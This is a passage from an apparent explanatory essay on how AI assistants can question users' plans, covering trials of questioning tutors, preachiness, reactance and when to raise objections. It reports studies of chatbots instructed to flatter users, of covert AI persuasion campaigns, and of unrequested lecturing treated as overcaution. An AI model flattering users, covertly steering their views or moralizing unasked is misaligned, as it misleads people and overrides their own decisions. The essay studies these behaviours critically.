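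Before asking a question, the assistant can check whether the question allows more than one answer. "How many loaves can you bake in a day?" does, because a high number would strengthen the user's plan and a low one would weaken it, whereas "Don't you think forty loaves is too few?" pushes the user to agree.

Sometimes the assistant does know the answer, for instance when the baker has added up a column of costs wrongly. A tutor might still withhold it so that the student learns to find the mistake. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool that works this way. It looks for flaws in an essay's reasoning, asks about one at a time, and marks the passage for revision only after the writer has put the problem into words. That is reasonable in a writing class, but the baker just wants a correct total.

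### The steps

The wordings below continue the bakery example. No experiment seems to have tested these nine steps as a sequence, and the evidence for the individual steps varies. Whether to start the conversation is a separate decision. Once it has started, the assistant can combine steps and skip any that the user has already covered.

| Step | Better wording | Worse wording | Sign that it has failed |
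|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the view | "You think a bakery near the station could pay you a living wage within a year. Have I got that right?" | "So you want to bet your savings on bread?" | The user keeps correcting the wording |
| 2. Ask how sure they are | "How likely do you think that is, from 0 to 100%?" | "Are you really sure about this?" | The user says how much they want it, not how likely it is |
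| 3. Ask for the main reason | "What makes you most confident it'll work?" | "What on earth makes you think that?" | Irritation, often because the user has already explained |
| 4. Ask what would count against it | "What could you find out before March that would make you wait?" | "Would anything ever change your mind?" | "Nothing" |
| 5. Ask for one or two opposing reasons | "If it had closed by next Christmas, what would be the most likely reason?" | "Give me ten ways this could fail." | A straw man, or "I don't know" |
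| 6. Respond to the answer | "A morning at the station could mean two hundred customers. How could you find out whether you can bake that much?" | "Plenty of great bakers started small!" | One-word replies |
| 7. Supply a missing fact | "Your savings cover the rent, but I can't see any wages for you in the budget. Are they coming from somewhere else?" | "Have you thought about money?" | The user already knew, or doesn't see why it matters |
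| 8. Ask how sure they are now | "Are you more sure now, less sure or about the same?" | "So you're less sure now?" | Agreement to end the chat |
| 9. Stop | "That's all I wanted to ask. Shall I start on the write-up?" | "One last thing you might want to consider…" | The user has to end the questioning |

Restating the view lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the assistant builds on it. Favero and colleagues cite research in which students rejected a system's feedback on their ideas when they believed it had misinterpreted them. If the user corrects the wording twice, the assistant should ask them to state the view in one sentence, then use their sentence.

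The assistant has to ask how confident the user is before raising any objections, or there will be nothing to compare the second confidence level with. The question should also be about a claim that could turn out to be true or false. "I want to work for myself" isn't that kind of claim, though the baker could still say how likely they are to feel the same way after a year of four o'clock starts. People who dislike percentages can say "fairly sure" instead.

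Users often give their main reason before the assistant asks for it. In a small trial of Critical Inker, one of the four people who used its questioning chatbot complained that it asked a question their essay answered in the next few sentences. If the baker has already mentioned their friends, the assistant can go straight to a critical question about those friends.

In step 4, unlike step 5, the user sets a standard before any evidence comes in. If the baker says that selling fewer than fifty loaves at a weekend stall would make them wait, they will find it harder to explain away selling thirty. If the baker answers "nothing", the plan may never have been mainly about money. The assistant can then ask what it is about, or accept the answer and move on.

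A straw man is an objection so weak that nobody would hold it, such as "some people don't like bread." Users may offer one as a joke or because they find it hard to argue against themselves. Some of Koriat's volunteers had this difficulty and wrote supporting reasons by mistake. The assistant can ask what someone who has run a bakery would worry about. It shouldn't refute the straw man, because that would only make the user more confident without good reason.

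If the user says "I don't know," the assistant can make the question easier once, perhaps by asking only about the first month. MAIKE has a button that rewords its latest question without giving away an answer. After pressing it, students went on to discuss an idea 35% of the time, compared with 18% for students using the same button with a plain chatbot. If the easier question doesn't help, the assistant should give its own best objection and stop asking.

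The reply in step 6 should build on the user's objection, and a critical question often helps. If the assistant has several facts for step 7, it can mention the most important one and offer the others. It should also give the fact's source so the user can check it.

The second confidence level is the hardest answer to interpret. Someone who drops from 80% to 40% and adds "fine, you're probably right" may just want to end the conversation. Asking once what made the difference usually separates a real change from a polite one, because a person who has changed their mind can name the reason. Small changes mean little, as the people who only watched a video in Li's experiment showed.

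The assistant also needs a limit on its questions, since it could always ask another. MAIKE lets students move on whenever they like and moves on automatically after five exchanges in each stage of a question. That limit is generous even for a two-hour school session. Someone who came to have a plan written up will probably tolerate two or three questions, after which the assistant should write the plan.

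### A worked conversation

Ruth pays $45 a month for her gym. She tells an assistant that she wants to cancel and pay $12 a visit instead, pastes in the gym's price list, and asks whether she's missing anything.

The assistant replies, "So you expect paying per visit to cost less over the next year than staying a member. Is it just about the money?" Ruth says it is. The assistant asks how sure she is, from 0 to 100%, and she says 85%. When it asks what she's basing that on, she says the gym's app shows 22 visits last year.

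The assistant works out that 22 visits would cost $264, while a year's membership costs $540. It asks, "How many visits would it take to change your mind?" Ruth divides $540 by $12 and gets 45.

"What might get you there 45 times next year?" the assistant asks. Ruth says she could always become a bodybuilder. The assistant doesn't argue with this and asks, "Is there anything more likely than that?" Ruth says she runs outdoors for most of the year, but last winter she hated running in the dark and often stayed at home. She might use the gym once a week from November to February, which would add about 17 visits.

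"That would make 39 visits, or $468, so it gets a lot closer," the assistant says. "Your price list also shows that a visit will go up to $13 next month, which would make it $507. Are you more sure now, less sure or about the same?" Ruth says she's still at 85%, because she'd save $33 even with a busy winter. The assistant agrees with her reasoning and offers to draft the cancellation email.

Ruth is right not to change her mind, even though she found a serious objection and the assistant added a fact that strengthened it. In the branch of argumentation theory that *TRACE* draws on, an argument stands if every argument attacking it is defeated by one that stands. The objection about dark winter evenings counted against Ruth's plan until the arithmetic defeated it.

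Ruth's brother Dan has the same membership, plan and 85% confidence. His app shows 38 visits last year, which would have cost $456, so he seems to be right too. But when the assistant asks what might take him past 45 visits, he remembers that he stayed away for three months with a bad knee. Thirty-eight visits in nine months is about 51 a year, which would cost $663 at the new price. Dan lowers his confidence to 20% and keeps his membership.

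The assistant asked Dan and Ruth the same question without knowing which of them would need to change their mind. Dan's answer depended on something only he knew, and the price rise was in a list that Ruth had pasted in but hadn't read closely.

### Evidence on questioning by AI

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an encouraging early experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI system's explanation of what was right or wrong with the statement, and some got the same information as a question. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* describes one of the statements, that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing a game. The AI system's question was whether one aggressive player meant that anyone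 who plays such games would be aggressive.

In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who got questions caught more of the flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help. They also wanted more information before making up their minds. The study influenced later designs, including Critical Inker and Microsoft's guidance for software designers, *AI-framed questioning*.

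But Danry's AI system was always correct, so its question about the stabbing was like a tutor's, asked about an argument already known to be bad. The statements were also other people's claims, which people tend to judge more critically than their own. The result supports wording a known flaw as a question, at least when the user can work out the answer from the information in front of them. It is weaker evidence about questioning the baker, who is attached to the plan and may well be right.

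An assistant that makes mistakes can send people looking for flaws that aren't there. The model behind Critical Inker correctly judged whether one statement followed from another in 87 of 100 test pairs. Suppose an essay has ten steps of reasoning, one of them flawed, and the model is right 87% of the time on both sound and flawed steps. On average it would flag 0.87 flawed steps and 9 × 0.13 = 1.17 sound ones, so more than half of its questions would be about sound reasoning. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the problem remains whenever most of what a user says is right. Asking "How does that follow?" does less damage than asking a question that assumes something is wrong.

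The trial of the MAIKE chatbot is the closest test of structured questioning over a whole conversation. In June and July 2026, 65 students at four Swiss schools wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then spent about an hour revising it with a chatbot. Half used MAIKE, which looked for weak points in the essay, wrote eight critical questions, picked one, and kept notes on what the student had understood. The other half used a plain tutoring chatbot that ran on the same language model with a single set of instructions. Neither chatbot would write any of the essay.

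Two teachers graded the essays without knowing which chatbot each student had used. Essays improved for 12 of the 30 students with MAIKE and 13 of the 32 with the plain chatbot, not counting three students who barely took part. None got worse with MAIKE and three did with the plain chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More students improved the logic of their essays with the plain chatbot (34%) than with MAIKE (17%), so MAIKE had no visible benefit over the plain chatbot for the finished essays.

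Of the messages students typed to MAIKE, 56% were about the argument itself, compared with 44% for the plain chatbot, whose users more often asked about wording or wanted general feedback. A comparison of individual students found a difference in the same direction, but it was no longer reliable after Favero and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

MAIKE users who more often discussed an idea and then substantially changed the essay tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49). Users of the plain chatbot showed no such pattern (−0.14). This was one of thirteen measures, and keen students may do more of everything, so the result is only weak evidence that an objection helps most when it leads to a change. For the baker, that would mean adding the untested baking capacity to the plan as something to check before March.

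The trial can't show whether Socratic questions work better than no questions, because both chatbots held back answers and encouraged students to think first. Favero and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 with better results for questioning. In one, Li-Jen Wang found that students who used an assistant that only asked questions improved their use of evidence and counterarguments more than students who got the usual feedback from teachers and classmates. The assistant's questions came from a fixed list, which suggests that a simple version can be useful.

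### Choosing a good critical question

Language models can easily write critical questions, but they are less good at picking the ones worth asking. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 13 teams built systems to write three critical questions about each of 34 passages from real debates. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. The winning system, built on GPT-4o, wrote useful questions about two thirds of the time, and a smaller model given a simple instruction did so just over half the time.

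The winning team's system wrote eight questions, half of them from Walton's types, and then had a model choose the best three. In an earlier test with smaller models, 59% of the questions the model chose were useful, compared with 56% of those chosen at random. Perfect choices would have reached 94%, so the eight nearly always included three good questions, but the model often failed to recognize them. Today's models are far more capable, but a developer should still test an assistant's choice of questions as well as its ability to write them.

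People find it hard to judge usefulness too. Two trained annotators had a kappa of 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had language models label the questions without any examples for comparison, the models' agreement with people never exceeded 0.1. The common faults are easier to recognize: a question that would fit any text, one that brings in something the speaker never mentioned, one that misreads the argument, and one that only tests whether somebody has read it. Nobody put the questions to the speakers, so the competition doesn't show whether a useful question makes a person think harder.

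Researchers also call the short challenges that an AI tool adds to make people think "provocations". In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) look back on two such tools. ArtBot asks people about paintings, for example whether their interpretation changes once they know the artist worked during a revolution. Privy helps software designers find privacy risks and words its suggested fixes as questions. Both tools require people to contribute something of their own before getting more help.

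Many people stopped to think, and some said the questions raised points they hadn't considered. Others wanted an answer and became mildly frustrated. People who knew the subject well sometimes found the questions condescending or redundant, while beginners sometimes deferred too much to the tools. If the baker mentions ten years in a hotel kitchen, the assistant should skip "Do you know how early bakers get up?" and ask something about running a shop.

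Von Davier and colleagues suspect that questions specific to the subject work better than a general "Why?", but they didn't compare the two, and only a few dozen people took part in their studies. Perkins's interviewer got good results with general questions alone. An assistant should probably ask a specific question when it has one, but shouldn't invent a detail just to avoid sounding general.

### Why the trials of AI tutors disagree

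Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of a questioning AI with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 math classes used Gemini in its Guided Learning mode for about half of their lessons over eight weeks. Students worked in pairs, and the teacher introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards. About 76% of Gemini's messages asked questions to guide students, and only 2% gave a solution.

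Those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. Students who were already good at math gained the most.

In Tennessee, the gains were much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling students at 18 middle schools who practiced math on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI.

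Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a math question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a tutor, but most students don't use it that way.

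Khan Academy designed Khanmigo to withhold answers out of concern that a chatbot would otherwise do students' work for them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm.

The school trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee differed in many ways, including their length, their students and what the comparison classes did, but most clearly in who kept the conversation going. In Sierra Leone, a teacher planned the session and a classmate sat at the same screen, while students in Tennessee had to decide for themselves to ask for help, and mostly didn't. Neither trial isolated the effect of the questions, so we can't tell from the results whether Gemini asks better ones.

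A person chatting with an assistant about a plan has no teacher in the room either, so they are likely to give short, half-hearted answers. The baker has a stronger reason to engage than a student in a compulsory math session, because their own money is at stake, but an assistant should still expect many users to answer the first question in only a few words.

### Study and learning modes

The main AI companies already offer question-based modes that users can switch on. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It uses questions, hints and short quizzes to take students through a problem, and they can turn it off mid-conversation. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and later opened it to other users. In this mode, Claude might ask how a student would approach a problem or what evidence supports their conclusion. Google's Guided Learning followed in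 August 2025 and breaks a problem into steps, with questions along the way.

All of these are mainly for coursework, where the questions can usually lead to a right answer. Users who turn one on have also agreed to some extra effort, which the baker, typing into an ordinary chat, has not. If a developer reused a study mode's instructions there, the assistant would hold back information about the lease and keep asking questions until the baker gave up.

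## When to ask, and how to avoid preaching

The baker asked for help writing up a plan, not for an opinion of it, so even a well-worded question about next Christmas may sound like the start of a lecture. Preachiness is unrequested judgment or instruction about what the user ought to think. To avoid it, the assistant has to decide whether to raise an objection at all, as well as how to word it.

### Signs of preachiness

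Readers often sense that a reply is preachy but can't say why. Six features account for most preachiness, and a reader can mark each one in a transcript.

| Feature | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the user | "It's a bit irresponsible to leave a steady job." | The sentence is about the user's character or motives, not the plan |
| Stating duties | "You owe it to your family to think about security." | A "should" or "must" that rests on no law, fact or goal of the user's |
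| Repeating caveats | "Again, new businesses are risky." | The warning has appeared before and nothing has changed since |
| Asking a question with one permitted answer | "Don't you think your savings should come first?" | Any answer but "yes" would bring more questions |
| Challenging only one political side | A supporter of rent control has to give evidence, and an opponent doesn't | The reply changes when the user's politics change |
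| Going on after a refusal | "Sure, I'll write it. But have you at least considered…" | The user has already said no |

Whether most of these are preachy depends on context. "You must register as a food business before you sell bread" isn't preachy, because it states a legal duty the baker needs to know about. A frank answer to "Am I being selfish?" isn't preachy either, because the baker asked for a judgment.

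One-sided political challenge is the only feature that a reader can't detect from a single reply. An assistant might have good reason to ask a supporter of rent control for evidence, but someone has to send the same request from an opponent and compare the replies to find out whether it treats both sides alike. The replies needn't match exactly, since one user may have made a factual mistake that the other didn't.

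### Two replies rewritten

Suppose the assistant answers the baker like this: "Opening a bakery is a big step! It's important not to let excitement cloud your judgment, and many small businesses fail. Have you really thought about what this means for your family? Make sure you have a safety net before you do anything rash. That said, here's a draft."

A better reply is: "Here's the draft. I left the staffing section blank because your notes don't say who'll serve customers while you bake. How many loaves have you made in a day so far?"

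The revised response puts the draft first and cuts the remarks about excitement and rashness, along with a warning that wasn't about the baker's own plan. The new question has many possible answers and concerns a gap in the document the baker asked for. It's also a tougher challenge than the original, because the baker could agree that many small businesses fail and soon forget it, but can't fill in the staffing section without working out whether one person can do both jobs.

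The second user wants help with a letter opposing a homeless shelter on their street because they expect it to bring crime. A preachy assistant replies, "I can help, but please remember that people experiencing homelessness deserve compassion. How would you feel if you had nowhere to sleep? Perhaps your letter could suggest ways to welcome the shelter."

An acceptable assistant writes the letter and adds, "The council will probably ask why you expect more crime. Do you have figures from a similar shelter? If not, I'd cut that paragraph, because it's the easiest one to dismiss."

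The first reply questions the user's decency and tries to replace their goal with another. The second tests the factual claim the letter depends on, and gives a reason that matters to someone who wants the letter to succeed. The assistant should ask the same question about figures if a neighbor writes in favor of the shelter and says it won't affect crime.

### How users react to a challenge

Braden Hall and William Hart (2026) had 438 people pick a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with a chatbot. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the experiment, describes three versions of the chatbot. One affirmed what the person thought, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

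People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

Longer replies are a sign of effort, but people may also write more to defend themselves. As Lee points out, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered one conversation about one kind of problem.

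Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people similarly disliked being challenged even when the chatbot was instructed to be respectful. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others were told to flatter users, mildly or strongly, and the fourth had no added instructions. They ran all four through standard tests, then had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions.

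| | Objective | No instructions | Mild flattery | Strong flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests: accepted the user's framing of a problem | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Tests: right answer after a user pushed for a wrong one | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Discussions: person's opinion changed | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions: person's confidence fell | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

The objective version was the best at sticking to correct answers, but people rated it lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. People also found it the least respectful. Making the model more flattering than usual didn't improve ratings, so developers have little to gain from doing so.

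The objective version didn't change more minds, but it seems to have lowered confidence more often than the version without instructions. That finding was borderline once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The policies had no agreed right answer, so the discussions can't show whether lower confidence meant better calibration. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the same four chatbots. People using the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 7 for the mildly flattering version, but no version led to clearly better emails.

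The low ratings might reflect a dislike of disagreement or of the chatbot's manner, and these studies can't separate the two. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments that varied the manner. A chatbot challenged 1,035 American adults on deeply held political views, such as those on gun regulation. One version was blunt. Another hedged its claims, acknowledged the person's view and avoided flatly contradicting it. A third also paraphrased what people said and asked them questions. People who talked to the third version ended with less extreme views, less dislike of opponents and more willingness to talk to someone who disagreed. So people don't necessarily harden their views when a chatbot challenges them, even on subjects they care about.

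### Reactance

Reactance is the urge to resist when people feel pressured. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. When people believe they are free to choose and someone seems to be taking that choice away, they become annoyed and try to get it back. They often want the threatened option more than before.

If the assistant tells the baker to keep their job, the baker may start listing reasons to leave. Each new reason makes them more certain, so the advice can backfire even if it was right. Brehm's theory predicts a stronger reaction when the choice matters more and the pressure is heavier, so "you must" is a poor way to advise someone on a decision that affects their career, savings and daily life.

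Telling users they have a choice can reduce the pressure. In 2000, Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual found that strangers were more likely to give someone money for a bus fare when told they were free to refuse. An assistant can similarly say that it will write the plan whatever the baker answers. But the experiment shows that this wording makes people more likely to comply, so the assistant should use it only when the user's answer won't affect the help they get.

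The reasons an assistant gives can also make users resist its advice. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots presented the same accurate facts in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. The advice consistently backfired when those terms clashed with the user's values. If the baker wants independence more than money, the assistant should explain that a five-year lease would tie them down, rather than that it offers a poor return.

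Some users have the opposite problem and resist too little. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI system tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy winning someone over but assume an AI can't be persuaded, so arguing with it seems pointless. By not arguing, they miss the chance to remember the reasons for their own view.

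When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its position, the participants argued more, and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. An assistant that challenges the baker should therefore say that it may be wrong, ask what it has missed, and withdraw the objection if the baker answers it well. If the baker goes quiet, the assistant shouldn't assume that it has convinced them.

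### Provoking users or answering them

Some researchers think assistants are far too obliging. In a 2024 essay, *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Advait Sarkar argued that AI tools should act as provocateurs, criticizing work and raising alternatives, because people who merely accept or reject a machine's output stop thinking critically about it. The same year, Alice Cai, Ian Arawjo and Elena Glassman went further in *Antagonistic AI*, arguing that a system that interrupts, confronts or even insults people could sometimes help them by challenging their assumptions or making them more resilient. They attached conditions, including that users should consent.

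*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides some support for this worry. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI system got wrong. When its advice was available, almost nobody declined. People with the advice were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes helped, but people still declined far less often than they did without AI.

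The researchers deliberately made the system's advice bad, so the figures would look better with a system that was usually right. The results also suggest that the assistant could admit when it doesn't know, which is a milder remedy than provocation.

Some users want an assistant to answer only the question they asked. An adult who asks for a business plan has usually thought about the business, often for months, while the assistant knows only what they typed. An unrequested challenge takes up users' time even when their plans are sound. It also makes the assistant the one who decides which of their choices need defending.

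*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests why neither side's preference works for everyone. Its 24 participants used a chatbot with six kinds of deliberate obstacle, some of which made people contribute something themselves or limited their access to the chatbot's text. All six made the work slower and harder, and made people feel that the result was more their own. They improved memory less consistently. The same obstacle could get one person more involved and only hinder another, depending on what they were trying to do.

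Much of the disagreement concerns assistants that withhold help until the user has done some thinking, as study modes do. But an assistant can help first and ask afterwards. Once the baker has the draft, a single question below it takes a few seconds to read, and they can ignore it. Some people will take the draft and never read the question, which is acceptable unless they are about to do something they can't undo.

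### Three ways to begin

The easiest case is a user who asks for criticism. When a user says "What am I missing?" or "Be brutal," the assistant can raise several objections or run a full premortem. The permission covers only the subject the user named, so a request for brutal comments on their prose doesn't invite the assistant's opinion of their divorce.

Otherwise, the assistant can offer once: "Here's the write-up. Do you want to spend two minutes looking for weak points before you show it to the bank?" This way, the assistant tells the user what the task is, how long it will take and why it might be useful. If the user declines or ignores the offer, the assistant drops the subject. An offer avoids most of the pressure that causes reactance.

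The people who would gain most from an offer to argue against their views may be the least likely to accept it. Someone who is certain of a plan sees no reason to look for faults in it, and the students in Tennessee seldom used a tutor that was one click away. An assistant that only makes offers will mainly help people already inclined to doubt themselves.

The third way is to raise the objection without being asked. The assistant should normally do the task first, then ask one question or state one fact. It shouldn't disguise the challenge as small talk or pretend it needs the answer to finish the draft. A short introduction, such as "One thing I'd check before March", is enough.

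### Deciding whether to start

An objection can help a user avoid a mistake, but it can also scare them out of a good decision. Let *p* be the chance that the plan has the flaw the assistant suspects, *q* the chance that mentioning it would save the user from the resulting loss, and *L* the size of that loss. If the plan is in fact sound, let *r* be the chance that the objection puts the user off it anyway, and *G* what the plan is worth to them. The interruption itself costs *c*. Speaking up is worthwhile on average when

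*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *G* + *c*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the baker can't bake enough bread and, if so, a 30% chance that a question would prevent a $30,000 loss. The expected benefit of asking is 0.2 × 0.3 × $30,000 = $1,800. There is also an 80% chance that the bakery is sound. If a sound bakery is worth $50,000 to the baker and the question has a 2% chance of making them give it up, the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $800, plus a few dollars for their time. The assistant should ask, because the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm.

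A more alarming version of the question might put off 5% of people with sound plans. The expected harm would then be $2,000, and the assistant would do better to say nothing. An assistant can't know these numbers, but the example shows why high stakes alone don't justify a challenge. High stakes also increase the harm from a false alarm, so the wording matters most in the conversations where an objection could help most.

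In practice, an assistant could work through four steps:

1. Follow the user's stated purpose. Give criticism if they asked for it, and stop if they refused it, unless a serious new fact comes up.
2. Check for distress. If the user is upset, respond to that before discussing the merits of anything. If someone may be in danger, deal with the danger first.
3. Separate facts from values. Correct a factual mistake that affects the result, whether or not the user asked. Leave their values alone unless they want to discuss them.
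4. Weigh the stakes and how easily the user could reverse the decision. Raise one objection unasked if the stakes are high and the decision is hard to undo. If only one of these is true, offer once. If neither is, as when somebody wants to paint a bedroom dark green, just help.

The second step comes up often. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counseling, and about 80 of those (17.8%) said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. Some of those decisions were no doubt good. An upset person may take a request for counterarguments as a sign that the assistant has sided against them.

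Here is how the steps apply to four people.

A man wants help with a form to withdraw his whole pension, which he plans to lend to a friend's restaurant. He is calm and has neither asked for criticism nor refused it. He could lose his retirement savings, and he may be unable to reverse the decision. The assistant should speak up before it helps with the form. It can mention that the withdrawal may be taxable and ask, "If the restaurant closed in two years, what would you live on?" If he says he has a second pension, the assistant accepts the answer and goes back to the form.

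A woman whose mother died last week wants a resignation letter to send in the morning so she can move back to her hometown. The stakes are high too, but she is grieving, and a premortem would be cruel. The assistant can offer condolences, write the letter and ask whether it has to go tomorrow or whether her employer might give her leave first. That question doesn't make her defend her decision, and waiting a week would keep both options open.

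A man of 32 asks how to prepare for a vasectomy because he never wants children. The assistant should answer his question and mention that surgeons can't always reverse the operation. Asking "Are you sure you won't regret it?" would pressure him without informing him, and whether to have children is a question about what he wants from life. A rule based only on stakes and reversibility would have the assistant challenge him anyway, because the operation is serious and may be permanent.

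A student asks for a speech in favor of lowering the voting age to 16 for a class debate. The topic is political and mostly about values, so the assistant should not try to change the student's view. It can still offer to list the other team's best replies, because a debater needs to know them. If the student's notes include a wrong turnout figure, the assistant should correct it, just as it would for a student on the other team.

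### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework. The first version, released in 2024, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviors, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, this default would make any unrequested counterargument hard to justify.

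OpenAI changed this guidance in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a balance in which the assistant doesn't steer users with an agenda but does clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so a user who wants a harsher critic can ask for one.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked as a failure of excessive caution, along with adding needless caveats. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, though it may voice concerns. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be willing to disclose, the constitution treats that as a warning sign.

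An assistant could ask the baker about next Christmas under either company's rules. Neither set of rules specifies how often it should ask such questions, so a developer still needs something like the four steps.

### Whether questioning is covert persuasion

People who answer a series of questions may think they reached the conclusion alone, even though someone else chose every question, whereas people who hear an argument know that somebody is trying to convince them. The theory of self-persuasion holds that people trust their own reasons more than other people's. If so, a skilled questioner can use that trust. This objection to asking questions becomes more serious as the technique becomes more effective.

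Some questioners do want to lead people to a particular conclusion. Meyer and colleagues built their questioning chatbot to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. It did no better than a writing task, but a more effective version would have raised the same concern about steering users. Tomaino's finding makes this concern more pressing, since people seem to resist an AI less to begin with. An assistant with a billion users could also influence a whole society by asking all of them the same slanted question.

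The best reply is that the assistant should be open about its purpose and apply the method to views on all sides. It can say, "I'm going to ask about the weak points, and you may well have good answers," so that the user can refuse or answer cautiously. Applying the method to all sides means questioning a view because the user might have overlooked something, not because the assistant dislikes the conclusion.

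Being open about trying to persuade doesn't seem to make an assistant much less persuasive, judging by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their covert chatbot was far less persuasive than a single open conversation, partly because it rarely had a chance to bring up its topic. Four in ten of the people assigned to it never saw it mention a universal basic income.

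That can't explain the whole difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the campaign affected only those people, its effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is only a fifth of the 0.36 for an open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and this may have mattered more than the secrecy.

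Users partly noticed the covert campaign. Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations), and they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that secretly steers people therefore risks losing some users while gaining very little influence. But the covert chatbot slipped in arguments rather than leading people through questions, so the experiment can't show that covert questioning would be equally weak.

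An assistant can also be even-handed without losing its users' trust. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which chatbots that gave balanced news could earn trust across the political spectrum, including from people with strong conspiracy beliefs.

An assistant shouldn't press equally hard on every belief, even for the sake of treating all views alike, because asking for doubts can weaken sound beliefs too. Asking people to list reservations about the shape of the Earth, for example, would be even-handed but useless. How hard the assistant presses should depend on the evidence, not on the user's politics. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same prompts over time. Outsiders could also check for slanted questioning by sending matched requests from opposite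 sides.

Such checks should go beyond politics. People tend to announce a plan when they want to change something, so an assistant that questions plans will mostly question people who want to leave a job, move or start a business, and rarely those who stay put. Over many conversations, this would push users toward caution, even if nobody intended it. If a user mentions deciding to spend another ten years in a job they hate, the assistant has as much reason to ask what could make that a mistake as it had with the baker.

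## Training the behaviour

A developer who has decided when an assistant should question the baker can try to get it to do so by writing instructions, showing it example conversations, training it on comparisons between replies, or rewarding it for how whole conversations turn out. These methods are listed from cheapest to most expensive. Nobody seems to have published a model trained to get users to come up with counterarguments to their own opinions or plans. The best evidence comes from AI tutors trained to teach math and science by asking questions.

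A few other projects come close. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) presents a way to plan Socratic questions in counseling, where the beliefs are personal but the client has come to talk about them. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model ask about flaws in math problems, which are easier to verify than flaws in a business plan. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) trains a model on the reactions of users simulated by language models. It trains persuasion, since one of its tasks is getting people to give to charity.

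### From instructions to reinforcement learning

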